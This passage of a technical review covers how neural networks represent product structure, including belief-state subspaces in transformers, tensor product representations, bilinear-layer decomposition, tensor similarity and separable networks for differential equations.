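The separation is already present in the transformer's token embedding matrix, before the first layer. After training, this matrix has about 12 directions of appreciable size. That is the number expected if each token's vector is a sum of five vectors, one for each symbol the token stands for. Three of the symbols have three possible values and need two dimensions each, while the other two have four possible values and need three dimensions each, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

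This matters for the product view of networks because it shows that we can't infer how a network stores a belief from the belief's mathematical form. The belief has CP rank 1 at every step, but the network stores the factor vectors side by side instead of their product. It can leave the multiplication to the output, where the softmax turns a sum of scores, one per process, into a product of probabilities.

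### Tokens that may be noise

Separate storage is not surprising when it takes less space and loses no information. In a harder test, Shai and colleagues made separate storage lose information by replacing each token, with probability ε, by a random one.

Uncertainty about whether a token is genuine or noise makes the beliefs about different coins dependent. Suppose a genuine token raises the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 for each of two coins, but the token has an even chance of being noise that carries no information. The correct joint belief is the average of two probability tables, one for each case, and gives two heads a probability of 0.53. Each coin on its own has a 0.7 chance of heads, so treating the coins as independent would give only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one coin shows heads, the token was probably genuine, which makes heads on the other coin more likely. Over t tokens, the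 joint belief becomes a sum of up to 2ᵗ rank-one terms, one for each possible set of genuine tokens.

At every noise level tested, up to ε = 0.5, the transformers' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded. With ε at 0.05 or below, the final result barely differed from the case without noise. From 0.1 upwards, accounting for the variance took more dimensions as ε increased, though even at 0.5 the spread of variance looked more like the separate form than the joint one.

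Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards separate storage, which they abandon only under continued pressure from the training objective. The early phase is consistent with this, but it also has a simpler explanation. Separate beliefs carry most of the predictive information, so any learner that makes the largest gains first would learn the separate form before the joint one. The late phase is also ambiguous, because counting the dimensions that explain 95% of the variance could miss correlations between processes that the network stores in the remaining 5%.

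### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on the same five processes without noise gave similar but less tidy results. The table compares the recurrent networks with the transformers.

| Network or prediction | Width | Dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, joint table | – | 135 |
| Predicted, separate beliefs | – | 10 |
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| Transformer, processes in a chain | 120 | 10 |
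| Simple recurrent network | 32 | about 10 |
| Simple recurrent network | 64 | about 16 |

The two recurrent networks in the table were too narrow to hold the joint table. A third, of width 256, was wide enough, but its variance was still spread much more like the separate form. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember, spread their variance out more than simple recurrent networks of the same width, but a linear map could still recover all five beliefs from every network. The tendency toward the separate form therefore also appears in networks without attention, although it is sharper in transformers.

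### Limits of the design

These experiments are useful because the right answer is known in advance, down to the shape of each subspace. But the task is artificial, since its vocabulary contains every combination of symbols and its hidden structure has exactly five parts of nearly equal size.

The experiments are also limited because, in these processes, the probabilities of the next symbol completely determine the belief. For the Mess3 version used here, the probability that the next symbol is i equals 0.26 + 0.22 times the belief in state i. A network that predicts the next token correctly must therefore contain all ten numbers in some form, and the softmax at the end makes it convenient to have them in separate sums. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their experiments test how a network stores information it needs for its next output, but not whether it keeps beliefs that matter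 only later.

Shai and colleagues also did not alter the subspaces to see whether the predictions change accordingly. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, criticise some earlier work on belief states for the same omission, and for analysing only the kinds of cases included in the training data. They trained 45 transformers of about 4,000 weights each on a simpler problem with one hidden cause at a time, and kept some combinations of evidence out of training. The networks handled these combinations less accurately than familiar ones but far better than chance, and editing the internal belief changed the predictions in the way Bayes' rule requires. Nobody has yet run these tests on a network that tracks five beliefs at once.

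A similar experiment suggests some caution about perpendicular subspaces. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) trained a three-layer transformer on a vocabulary of 432 tokens that also combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, though with different settings. The directions that best separated the symbols of one process usually separated those of another too. This need not contradict Shai and colleagues, because principal component analysis can mix two perpendicular subspaces if they have similar variance. But someone who looked at such a network without knowing about the five processes would not see them neatly separated.

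### Mixtures of processes

Processes that run at the same time multiply the size of the joint table, while processes that exclude each other only add to it. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studied the second case, in which one of two Mess3 processes with different settings generates the whole sequence. A predictor must infer both which process is active and what state it is in.

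Suppose it gives process A a probability of 0.8 and believes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) about its states, and it gives process B 0.2 and believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The full belief lists A's states and then B's, each scaled by the probability of its process:

(0.48, 0.16, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04).

This is a direct sum of two scaled beliefs. As evidence for A accumulates, A's part grows and B's shrinks towards zero, so the possible scaled beliefs about each process form a cone.

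Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such sequences and found the cones in its activations. A linear map from the activations recovered the six numbers with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The six numbers vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of the next token vary in only two. The network therefore keeps distinctions that it does not need to predict the next token. The experiments with five parallel processes could not have shown this. The pattern appeared most cleanly when training started from small weights, which is also when tensor models learn few terms.

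Here the network does appear to store products. Each of the six numbers is the probability of a process times the probability of a state given that process, and a linear map cannot multiply the two afterwards. Storing the factors separately would not have saved any dimensions either. If we write the belief as a table with one row per process, it has rank 2 unless the rows are proportional, so one belief about the process and one about the state are not enough to rebuild it. Ray and colleagues point out that the network could instead store a normalised belief for each process and, elsewhere, the probability of each process. That takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 dimensions, the same as the joint belief, whose six numbers sum to 1.

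### Language models

Shai and colleagues expect large models to use the separate form too, because the number of dimensions it saves grows with the number of parts. Twenty processes with three states each would need about 3.5 billion dimensions for the joint table and 40 for separate beliefs. No model could store such a table, so the open question for real language is which correlations a model keeps in addition to the separate beliefs.

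Most evidence so far concerns whether models trained on text have belief states at all. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one language model write ordinary text while an added signal influenced its choice of words. The signal moved among eight states arranged in a ring. A new model of 110 million weights, trained only on the resulting text, tracked the hidden state. A linear map recovered the ideal belief with an R² of 0.49 and picked the right state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. Because only one variable was planted, the experiment cannot show how the model would have stored two. Levinson searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might hold beliefs. Five of 13 candidates predicted the next token better as mixtures than any single feature did, while none of three random controls passed. Only one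 of the five also responded to steering, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, come closer to the question of how a network represents two variables. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match the distribution. Its activations traced one curve as the mean varied and another, perpendicular to it, as the spread varied. Because the curves bend, moving the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also widened the predicted spread along the way. The researchers varied each quantity only while holding the other fixed, so the curves do not show whether the two effects add when both change.

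Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how the activations of ten models encode two counts at once. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four, and the counts were the number of sentences since each kind of change. With three values for each count, there are nine combinations. If the models stored the two counts side by side, the average activation for each combination would be one vector for the first count plus one for the second. If they stored a full joint table, with a separate perpendicular direction for each combination, this sum would miss half of the variation between the nine averages.

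The additive fit missed 10% on average, and between 5% and 17% in individual models. It missed 5% on data that were additive by construction, because of sampling error, so the counts are mostly separate, with a small joint part. Removing the plane that encoded the language count removed 84% of the linearly decodable information about that count, but only 3% of the information about the topic count. Removing the plane that encoded the topic count removed 57% of the information about that count and 2% of the information about the language count. The pattern held in five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and in four models for counts of up to 50 sentences, although the separation weakened as the counts grew.

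The planes were not perpendicular. The smallest angle between them averaged 54°, compared with 80° for random planes, and each plane carried some information about the other count. These counts are also simpler than beliefs, since the text determines them exactly and they have no uncertainty to share.

It is unclear whether the models use these planes. Their choice between an English and a German continuation depended on the position in the switching schedule. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then moved the activations from one language count to another, which changed the decoded count in 94% of cases. But this affected the choice of language no more than an equally large move in the topic plane did.

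## Finding product structure inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues could look for five separate beliefs because they had built the five processes. For most trained networks, nobody knows the parts in advance. Researchers can guess a structure and test whether the activations fit it, derive one from the weights, or measure how a network's behaviour responds to changes.

### Roles and fillers

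In 1990 Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a way for a network to store structured information, such as words in a particular order, in one list of numbers. His *tensor product representation* assigns a vector to each *role*, such as "first word", and to each *filler*, such as "boat". It takes the tensor product of each role with its filler and adds up the results:

B = r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂.

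Suppose the role vectors are (1, 0) for the first word and (1, 1) for the second, and the filler vectors are (1, 2) for "boat" and (3, −1) for "house". Then "boat house" becomes the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (3, −1), while "house boat" has rows (4, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the two word vectors without roles gives (4, 1) in both cases, so the word order is lost.

Recovering the first word requires a vector whose inner product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. Here that vector is (1, −1), so we subtract the second row from the first. For "boat house" this gives (1, 2), the vector for "boat". This recovery is called *unbinding*, and Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that it is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

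If the role vectors are one-hot, with the 1 in a different place for each role, the matrix lists the fillers row by row. This is a direct sum, the separate storage that Shai and colleagues found. An invertible linear map turns any linearly independent role vectors into one-hot vectors, so a tensor product representation with independent roles is a direct sum in different coordinates. The two differ in substance only when there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors, and then unbinding is generally inexact.

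### Fitting role-filler sums to networks

To test whether trained networks use tensor product representations, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They then fitted a formula to each network's final hidden state. The formula applies one linear map to a tensor product representation built from the numbers and their positions, and it explained about 94% of the variance. When they replaced the real hidden state with the formula's result, the network still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time.

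They also fitted the formula to larger models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The formula explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop in three language models of 8 to 20 billion weights, and over 90% in three models designed to summarise sentences as vectors.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether their formula could be used to change the models' behaviour. In a prompt that ends "the student will be seen by the", a model should name whoever saw the student in the previous sentence. Copying an activation from a prompt about a linguist into one about an actor can make the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy used their formula to compute the change in the activation instead of copying it from another prompt. Across layers and positions, the effects had correlations above 0.999 with those of real copying.

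The good fit in the copying test shows that the roles combine by addition, but not that the vectors for "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object share anything. The role vectors had 4 dimensions and the filler vectors 128, for only three roles and 82 words, so all the role-word products can be linearly independent. The linear map can then send each product to any vector, which means the formula fits any sum that has one arbitrary vector for each word in each role. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence for sharing in an exploratory experiment, where the formula still worked on some role-filler pairs they had left out of the fitting.

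### Squares and colours in Othello

Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512, on the moves of 20 million games of the board game Othello. The model was never given the board itself, but a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes weighted sums of the activations, can recover whether each of the 64 squares is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. The researchers call these three states colours, and the probe has one direction for each square and colour, or 192 in total.

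In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these separate directions with a factored probe. The probe applies a linear map to the activations to get a small matrix B, then scores square s and colour c as rₛ·B·f_c, where rₛ is a vector for the square and f_c a vector for the colour. They also compressed the 192 trained directions with a standard low-rank matrix approximation, which doesn't use the division into squares and colours.

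| Probe | Numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 192 separate directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Factored, square vectors of length 52 | 56,582 | 99% |
| Separate directions compressed to rank 80 | about 56,000 | 85% |
| Separate directions compressed to rank 120 | about 84,000 | 99% |

Most of the factored probe's apparent 42% saving in parameters has nothing to do with Othello. Adding the same amount to all three scores of a square does not change the predicted probabilities, so two directions per square are enough instead of three, for a total of 65,536 parameters. The factored probe uses only 14% fewer than that. The comparison with low-rank compression is also biased in the factored probe's favour, because Lee and colleagues trained it at its final size but compressed the separate directions after training.

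About 60% of the square vectors' nearest neighbours are also neighbours on the board, and the distances between rows and between columns explain 54% of the variance in how similar two square vectors are. Lee and colleagues ran two controls to measure how much of this structure the method itself produces. The explained variance was 24% when they replaced the activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its colour, and 3% when they trained the probe on boards with random colours. Both control probes were 99% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network organises squares like a board. The evidence that OthelloGPT does is the gap between its 54% and the 24% from random vectors.

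Even this evidence depends on how the probe was trained. Applying an invertible linear map to the square vectors can change their similarities, while a compensating change in the map that produces B leaves every score the same. The controls make the comparison fairer, but the square vectors are still not unique.

Lee and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by swapping one square's colour vector for another in the sum of products. The model's predicted legal moves then matched the edited board almost without error. Edits along the separate directions worked equally well, so this test shows that the model uses its board representation, but it is not evidence that the factored description is better. They do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps separate subspaces for squares and colours.

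### Taking a bilinear layer apart

A probe needs a guess about what to look for and data to train on. For some networks, the weights are enough. In a *bilinear layer*, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, and each output is a weighted sum of these products:

output i = Σₕ dₕ[i]·(aₕ·x)(bₕ·x).

The coefficients form an order-three tensor, with one index for the output and two for the input. The formula is a CP decomposition of this tensor, with one term dₕ ⊗ aₕ ⊗ bₕ per hidden unit, so the CP rank is at most the number of hidden units. Different tensors can give the same function, because only the symmetric part of each output's coefficient matrix affects the output. For example, swapping aₕ and bₕ in one unit changes the tensor but not the output.

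Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, take the layer apart one output at a time. For a chosen output, such as the score for the digit 5, the weights give a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, turn the score into a weighted sum of squares:

score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For the product xy, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives the earlier formula with two squaring neurons. Fixing the output replaces a difficult tensor problem with a routine matrix one. However, the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, and the patterns a network uses may not be. Each output also gets its own eigenvectors instead of sharing terms with other outputs.

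On MNIST, a network with one bilinear layer had only a few large eigenvalues per digit. For the digit 5, the leading eigenvectors resembled detectors for the top and bottom strokes. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge that almost no digit uses. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design masks that made it misread digits.

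Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. The network had to decide whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. A single eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector looked like that 1. The method cannot analyse the challenge's original network because it was not bilinear.

In a language model, the outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from *sparse autoencoders*, which learn many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One direction raises the probability of positive words after a negation such as "not". Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Because these are nearly opposite, their squared terms combine approximately into one product, as in p² − q² = (p + q)(p − q). The layer therefore roughly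 multiplies a signal for negative sentiment by a signal for negation, and the direction becomes active only when both are present. These two eigenvectors alone predict the direction's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

Pearce and colleagues picked that example by hand, but they report that two eigenvectors predict the activations of most directions with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the direction is active. The correlation depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

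### The price of a special layer

Most language models do not use bilinear layers. Many use SwiGLU, which also multiplies two weighted sums but passes one of them through an activation function first. In six-layer models with about 30 million weights, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss (prediction error) of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

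They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the activation function from its gates during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. Conversion produces a different model, so an explanation of the converted one may not hold for the original.

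Ordinary transformers contain one bilinear operation, the attention score before the softmax. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) represents the matrix behind each head's scores as a point in a three-dimensional space, and finds that the points for trained language models cluster near those of rank-one matrices. This suggests that standard networks contain simple products, but three numbers per matrix are not enough to prove that the matrices themselves are close to rank one.

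### Comparing two networks over all inputs

Comparing two networks' weights can make them look different even when they compute the same function. Comparing their outputs on test data can miss differences on other inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) proposes *tensor similarity*, which avoids both problems for networks made of multiplications. It is the cosine similarity between the networks' coefficient tensors, computed after removing the parts of each tensor that do not affect the output.

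For one bilinear layer with one output and no constants, suppose that the symmetric coefficient matrices of two networks are A and B. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the average product of the two outputs is

2·Σ A[i, j]·B[i, j] + (sum of A's diagonal)·(sum of B's diagonal).

The similarity of A and B is their average product divided by the square root of A's average product with itself and by the square root of B's. The average product of x² and y² is 1, and each has an average product of 3 with itself, so their similarity is 1/3. If one network computes xy with one product unit and another computes it with two squaring units, their similarity is exactly 1. A similarity of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other on every input. Values below 1 depend on the choice of normal inputs, which do not look like images or text.

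For deeper networks, the full tensor is too large to write down, so the algorithm moves up layer by layer, keeping only a matrix of inner products between the hidden units of the two networks. It removes redundancy within each layer but not across layers, so the guarantee holds in only one direction. For example, squaring neurons can compute (x² − y²)² either by squaring x² − y² or, as before, from x² + y² and 2xy. The algorithm compares x² − y² with x² + y² and with 2xy, gets zero both times, and assigns a similarity of 0 to two identical functions. A low similarity between deep networks may therefore only mean that they compute the same function in different ways.

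Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a bilinear network that reads house numbers from photographs. They first trained it normally, then continued with 10% of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labelled "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table gives the average similarity between saved versions of the network from the same phase of training, minus the average similarity between versions from different phases. A larger difference means the method detects the change more clearly.

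| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best but requires knowing the stamp. Tensor similarity needs no images because changing a quadratic function's coefficients changes its output on almost all inputs, not only on stamped images. This holds even where the change is too small to affect the answer. But the method still needs a version of the network from before the attack, and it can show that the network changed without showing why.

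Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tracked networks during training. When they removed the digit 9 from the training data, the part of the tensor for "9" again resembled its state before the network had learned that digit. In a network learning addition modulo 113, the tensor kept changing well after the network had started answering unseen sums correctly. In a two-layer language model with attention but no softmax, tensor similarity separated several phases of training that other measures blurred together, though the researchers did not establish what happened in each phase.

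### Which training examples matter together

Product structure can also appear in how a network responds to changes in its training data. If we divide the data into d groups and train a network on some of them, its accuracy is a function of d yes/no inputs, each recording whether a group was included. The full table of this function has 2ᵈ entries. Researchers can train only a few of these networks, so they fit a model, called a *datamodel*, to predict the accuracy of the rest. The usual datamodel adds up one contribution per group, so it cannot represent cases where two groups are useful only together or where one makes another redundant.

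*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) fits datamodels as CP decompositions or tensor trains rather than limiting their *interaction order*, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term of the function's polynomial. The AND of d inputs has order d but CP rank 1, while the sum x₁ + … + x_d has order 1 but CP rank d. Low order and low CP rank therefore don't imply each other, and which assumption suits the data better is an empirical question.

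Heidari and colleagues give a reason to expect low CP rank. If a network can answer a question only after seeing every group in some set, its success on that question is an AND. Its accuracy over m questions is the average of m ANDs, so the CP rank is at most m, however many groups each question needs. For two questions that each need four different groups, the order is 4 and the CP rank is 2. Interchangeable groups can also give low CP rank. If a question needs two facts and any of three groups can teach each fact, success is a product of two ORs, which has order 6 and CP rank 4.

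They tested this on a small transformer that learned to chain number relations from 24 groups of data, some of which were interchangeable. The groups have 16.8 million possible subsets. The table gives each datamodel's normalised squared error on unseen subsets after it was fitted to 512 or 1,024 trained networks.

| Datamodel | 512 networks | 1,024 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions | 0.687 | 0.669 |
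| Interaction order up to 2 | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Interaction order up to 3 | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Smooth kernel method | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| CP decomposition | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have the structure their method assumes, and the gains were smaller on more ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on facts about sports and music, the CP datamodel explained 67% of the variance in held-out results, compared with 58% for the sum. On news classification with 128 trained networks, the tensor train estimated the importance of individual groups slightly better than the alternatives, but low-order datamodels and the kernel method did better overall across different numbers of networks. Low CP rank is therefore a useful assumption when groups complement or replace one another, which is not true of all training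 data. It also describes the outcome of training, so a short decomposition does not mean that the network itself multiplies anything.

### Avoiding large decompositions

Finding the CP rank of a large tensor is NP-hard. Tarasov and colleagues note that fitting a decomposition of a chosen size becomes numerically unstable at high orders, and that researchers often stabilise it by requiring the factors to be non-negative, perpendicular or sparse. These requirements also influence which parts the researchers find.

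None of these studies finds the shortest CP decomposition of a trained network's own tensor, so they do not show how many product terms such a network needs. Pearce and colleagues decompose one matrix at a time, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare tensors without decomposing them. Lee and colleagues, and Zhang and McCoy, choose the roles and fillers by hand. Heidari and colleagues fit CP decompositions, but to tables with at most 24 inputs, and every entry they observe requires one training run.

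## Networks built as sums of products

If a network built as a CP decomposition with R terms predicts new data accurately, this shows that the target function is close to a sum of R products of one-input functions. Poor accuracy is harder to interpret, because the target may need more terms, the one-input functions may be too simple, or training may have failed to find a good fit.

### Fitting one input at a time

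Beylkin, Garcke and Mohlenkamp (2009), in *Multivariate Regression and Machine Learning with Sums of Separable Functions*, fitted such sums to scattered data points instead of complete tables. Their algorithm holds the functions of every input except one fixed. In the two-term model a₁(x)b₁(y) + a₂(x)b₂(y), fixing b₁ and b₂ makes their values at each data point known. If a₁ and a₂ are weighted sums of M basis functions, the prediction is linear in their 2M weights, and ordinary least squares finds the best weights. The algorithm then fixes a₁ and a₂, solves for b₁ and b₂, and repeats. The error on the training data never rises, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution.

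With d inputs, each step needs the product of the d − 1 frozen factors at every data point. Recomputing these products for every input would make the time per cycle grow with d². The algorithm instead keeps the products from the last step, multiplies in the factor it has just fitted and divides out the one it will fit next. The time per cycle is therefore proportional to the number of data points and to d. It also grows with the squares of R and M, so doubling the number of terms makes a cycle take four times as long.

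Using the same method on a complete table takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Accelerated Learning of High Dimensional Functions with a Tensor-Featured Training Network*, Pierce, Khoo and Yang (2026) used it to convert tables of values from trained networks with 5 to 40 inputs into 30-term CP decompositions, which they fed to a second network as an extra input. With five inputs of 500 values each, every least-squares step on the complete table would involve 62.5 billion combinations of the four frozen inputs, so they sampled 3,000 of them.

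### How quickly the error falls

Beylkin and colleagues tested their algorithm on three standard functions from statistics, using 20,000 points without noise. The first is

10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20·(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with five further inputs that have no effect. The other two give the impedance and the phase shift of an electrical circuit from four of its properties. They also fitted flight recordings of a helicopter, predicting how its rotation and velocity would change in the next time step. The table gives the share of the target's variance that the best fit left unexplained. The *tent functions* are triangular bumps of different widths.

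| Target | One-input functions | 1 term | 2 terms | 3 terms | 4 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | cubic polynomials | 8.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Impedance | cubic polynomials | 0.11% | 0.008% | 0.006% | – |
| Phase shift | polynomials | 21% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Phase shift | tent functions | 19% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Helicopter | tent functions | 75% | 58% | 40% | 25% |

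The three formulas need very few terms, although sin(πx₁x₂) has no exact finite decomposition. The helicopter data need more, and six terms still left 19% unexplained. Some of that may be unpredictable, since nobody knows how much noise the recordings contain or how much the wind mattered.

The number of terms is not the only limit on accuracy. The phase shift jumps from −90° to 90° when the first input is close to zero, and polynomials cannot follow the jump however many terms they have, but tent functions can. Ratios of polynomials also reached 0.4% with four terms, but Beylkin and colleagues abandoned them because they overfitted severely. Their denominators could come close to zero, which makes the ratios become very large.

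For a fairer test, Beylkin and colleagues used 200 noisy examples per function and compared their method's errors with those of ten other methods from an earlier study, including neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. Their method had the lowest error on the first two functions and the second lowest on the third. On the impedance function, tuning often led to a single term with straight-line factors, because the noise hid any finer structure.

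The results on six real data sets were more mixed. With polynomials, the method's median error ranked between second and sixth among nine or ten methods. With tent functions, it ranked second on five data sets and sixth on the other. The errors for the competing methods came from a study by other researchers, so Beylkin and colleagues could not have weakened the baseline deliberately. They also tuned their own settings in the same way as that study. But they had two attempts at the same test data, and they left out two data sets that consisted mostly of categorical variables.

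### Evaluating on a grid

The current version replaces the polynomials with small neural networks. Each input has its own network, which takes one number and outputs R numbers. The model multiplies the first outputs of all the networks together, does the same with the second outputs and so on, then adds up the R products.

The separable design needs far fewer network runs to evaluate a function on a grid. With three inputs and 100 points on each axis, the grid has a million points, and an ordinary network has to run once for each. Here, each input has its own network, which runs only 100 times because its output does not depend on the other two inputs. The 300 runs produce three tables of 100 × R numbers.

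Combining the tables with R = 16 takes about 16 million multiplications, which computers do very quickly as matrix products. An ordinary network with 200,000 weights would need about 200 billion for the same grid.

Derivatives also take little computation. The second derivative of a(x)b(y)c(z) with respect to x is a″(x)b(y)c(z), so only the network for x has to be differentiated, at 100 points. This helps in training a *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, which learns a solution to a differential equation without any examples of it. Training reduces the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation at many points, so it needs derivatives at each one.

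The saving depends on the points forming a grid. A million scattered points generally have a million different values of x, so each small network has to run a million times. A grid also requires a box-shaped region, so an irregular shape such as an engine part needs a change of coordinates first.

### Differential equations with random coefficients

Li and Onwunta (2026), in *S²-PINN*, credit Cho and colleagues (2023) with first showing that separable networks train much faster on differential equations. Li and Onwunta's network handles equations with random coefficients, such as those for heat spreading through a material whose conductivity is uncertain. It has to learn the solution for every possible value of the random quantities, which makes it possible to compute the solution's average and spread.

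Li and Onwunta group some inputs together, so each term is a function of position times a function of time times a function of all the random variables. The network uses 256 bumps in space, 17 waves in time and 56 polynomials in five random variables. A full coefficient tensor would have 256 × 17 × 56 = 243,712 entries, while their 16-term CP decomposition has about 5,300. The network has about 7,000 weights in total.

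The error in the average solution was between 0.1% and 0.4% on four test problems, compared with 1.1% to 1.8% for an ordinary PINN with 200,000 weights. Li and Onwunta made these tests by choosing the solution first and then working out which equation it satisfies. Three of the four problems share the same solution, which depends on the random variables through polynomials, the kind of function the network uses.

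Li and Onwunta conclude that the gain comes from combining CP with the polynomials. A CP network that learned its one-input functions instead of using polynomials had errors between 4.5% and 10.9%, worse than the ordinary PINN.

Two further problems had no solution chosen in advance. For a random heat source, the network's error in the average was 0.34%, compared with 20% for the ordinary PINN. But a plain polynomial fit with 2,520 basis functions and no product structure had an error of only 0.16%. For flow through porous ground, the network predicted the average better than the ordinary PINN but the spread much worse, with an error in the spread of 15.4% compared with the PINN's 5.4%. The flow depends on the random variables through an exponential, which low-degree polynomials approximate poorly. Raising the network's polynomials to degree 4 reduced its error in the spread to 4.2%, so their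 low degree had caused most of the error.

Li and Onwunta gave all the networks the same training budget but did not match their sizes, so the comparison does not show how well an ordinary PINN with 7,000 weights would do. On the heat problem, the smaller network used a quarter of the memory but trained for about 90 minutes, against 80 for the ordinary one. It trains on sampled points instead of a full grid, so it does not get the main saving of the separable design. Li and Onwunta also kept R at 16 in these tests, so the results do not show how the error changes with the number of terms.

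None of the nine baselines is a tensor train. Li and Onwunta prefer CP because a derivative in space changes only one factor of each term, and because each polynomial's coefficient is an explicit sum. Both reasons are weak, since such a derivative also changes only one matrix of a tensor train, and the train's coefficients are explicit matrix products. Direct comparisons of the two formats are rare, but in a datamodel experiment by Heidari and colleagues, the better format depended on the number of trained networks.

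### A general class of separable networks

*Separable neural architectures as a primitive for unified predictive and generative intelligence* (Batley, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of networks that includes plain sums of one-input functions, CP decompositions and tensor trains. The experiments test only the CP kind, usually with splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) as the one-input functions.

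Sums of products can approximate any continuous function on a box as closely as one likes. Multiplying a sum of r products by a sum of s products gives a sum of rs products, so the family is closed under multiplication as well as addition. It also contains the constants, and for any two different points it contains a function that takes different values at them. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem says that any family with these properties can approximate every continuous function on the box. The theorem puts no limit on the number of terms, so it is the continuous counterpart of the fact that every table has a CP decomposition.

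Their most informative experiment tests how the number of terms, R, affects the error. The target function describes a plume of material that drifts in a circle while it spreads out. Its six inputs are three space coordinates, time, the speed of rotation and the rate of spreading. For a fixed R, finer splines reduced the error steeply until it levelled off, and increasing R lowered the level it reached. With the best combinations of R and spline resolution, the error was about 0.24·N^(−0.68), where N is the number of weights.

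At this rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 30 times as many weights. The splines have to be only 1.8 times finer, because their error falls with the fourth power of their number, so the remaining factor of about 17 has to come from extra terms. An ordinary six-dimensional grid of cubic splines improves at almost the same rate, N^(−4/6). Batley and colleagues estimate that the product form needed about a thousand times fewer weights than such a grid, but it did not improve the rate.

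The plume's motion is probably the reason. On a grid of 100 positions and 100 times, a narrow ridge that stays at one position can be written as a single product. If the ridge moves one position per time step, the table is the 100 × 100 identity matrix, which needs 100 terms. Using position minus time as an input would reduce this to one term, but no single change of inputs is as simple when there are several speeds of rotation.

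When Batley and colleagues solved an equation for a wave that steepens into a shock, the error stayed below 0.02, but ripples appeared near the forming shock. Their one-input functions were waves and smooth polynomials, which generally produce ripples near a jump.

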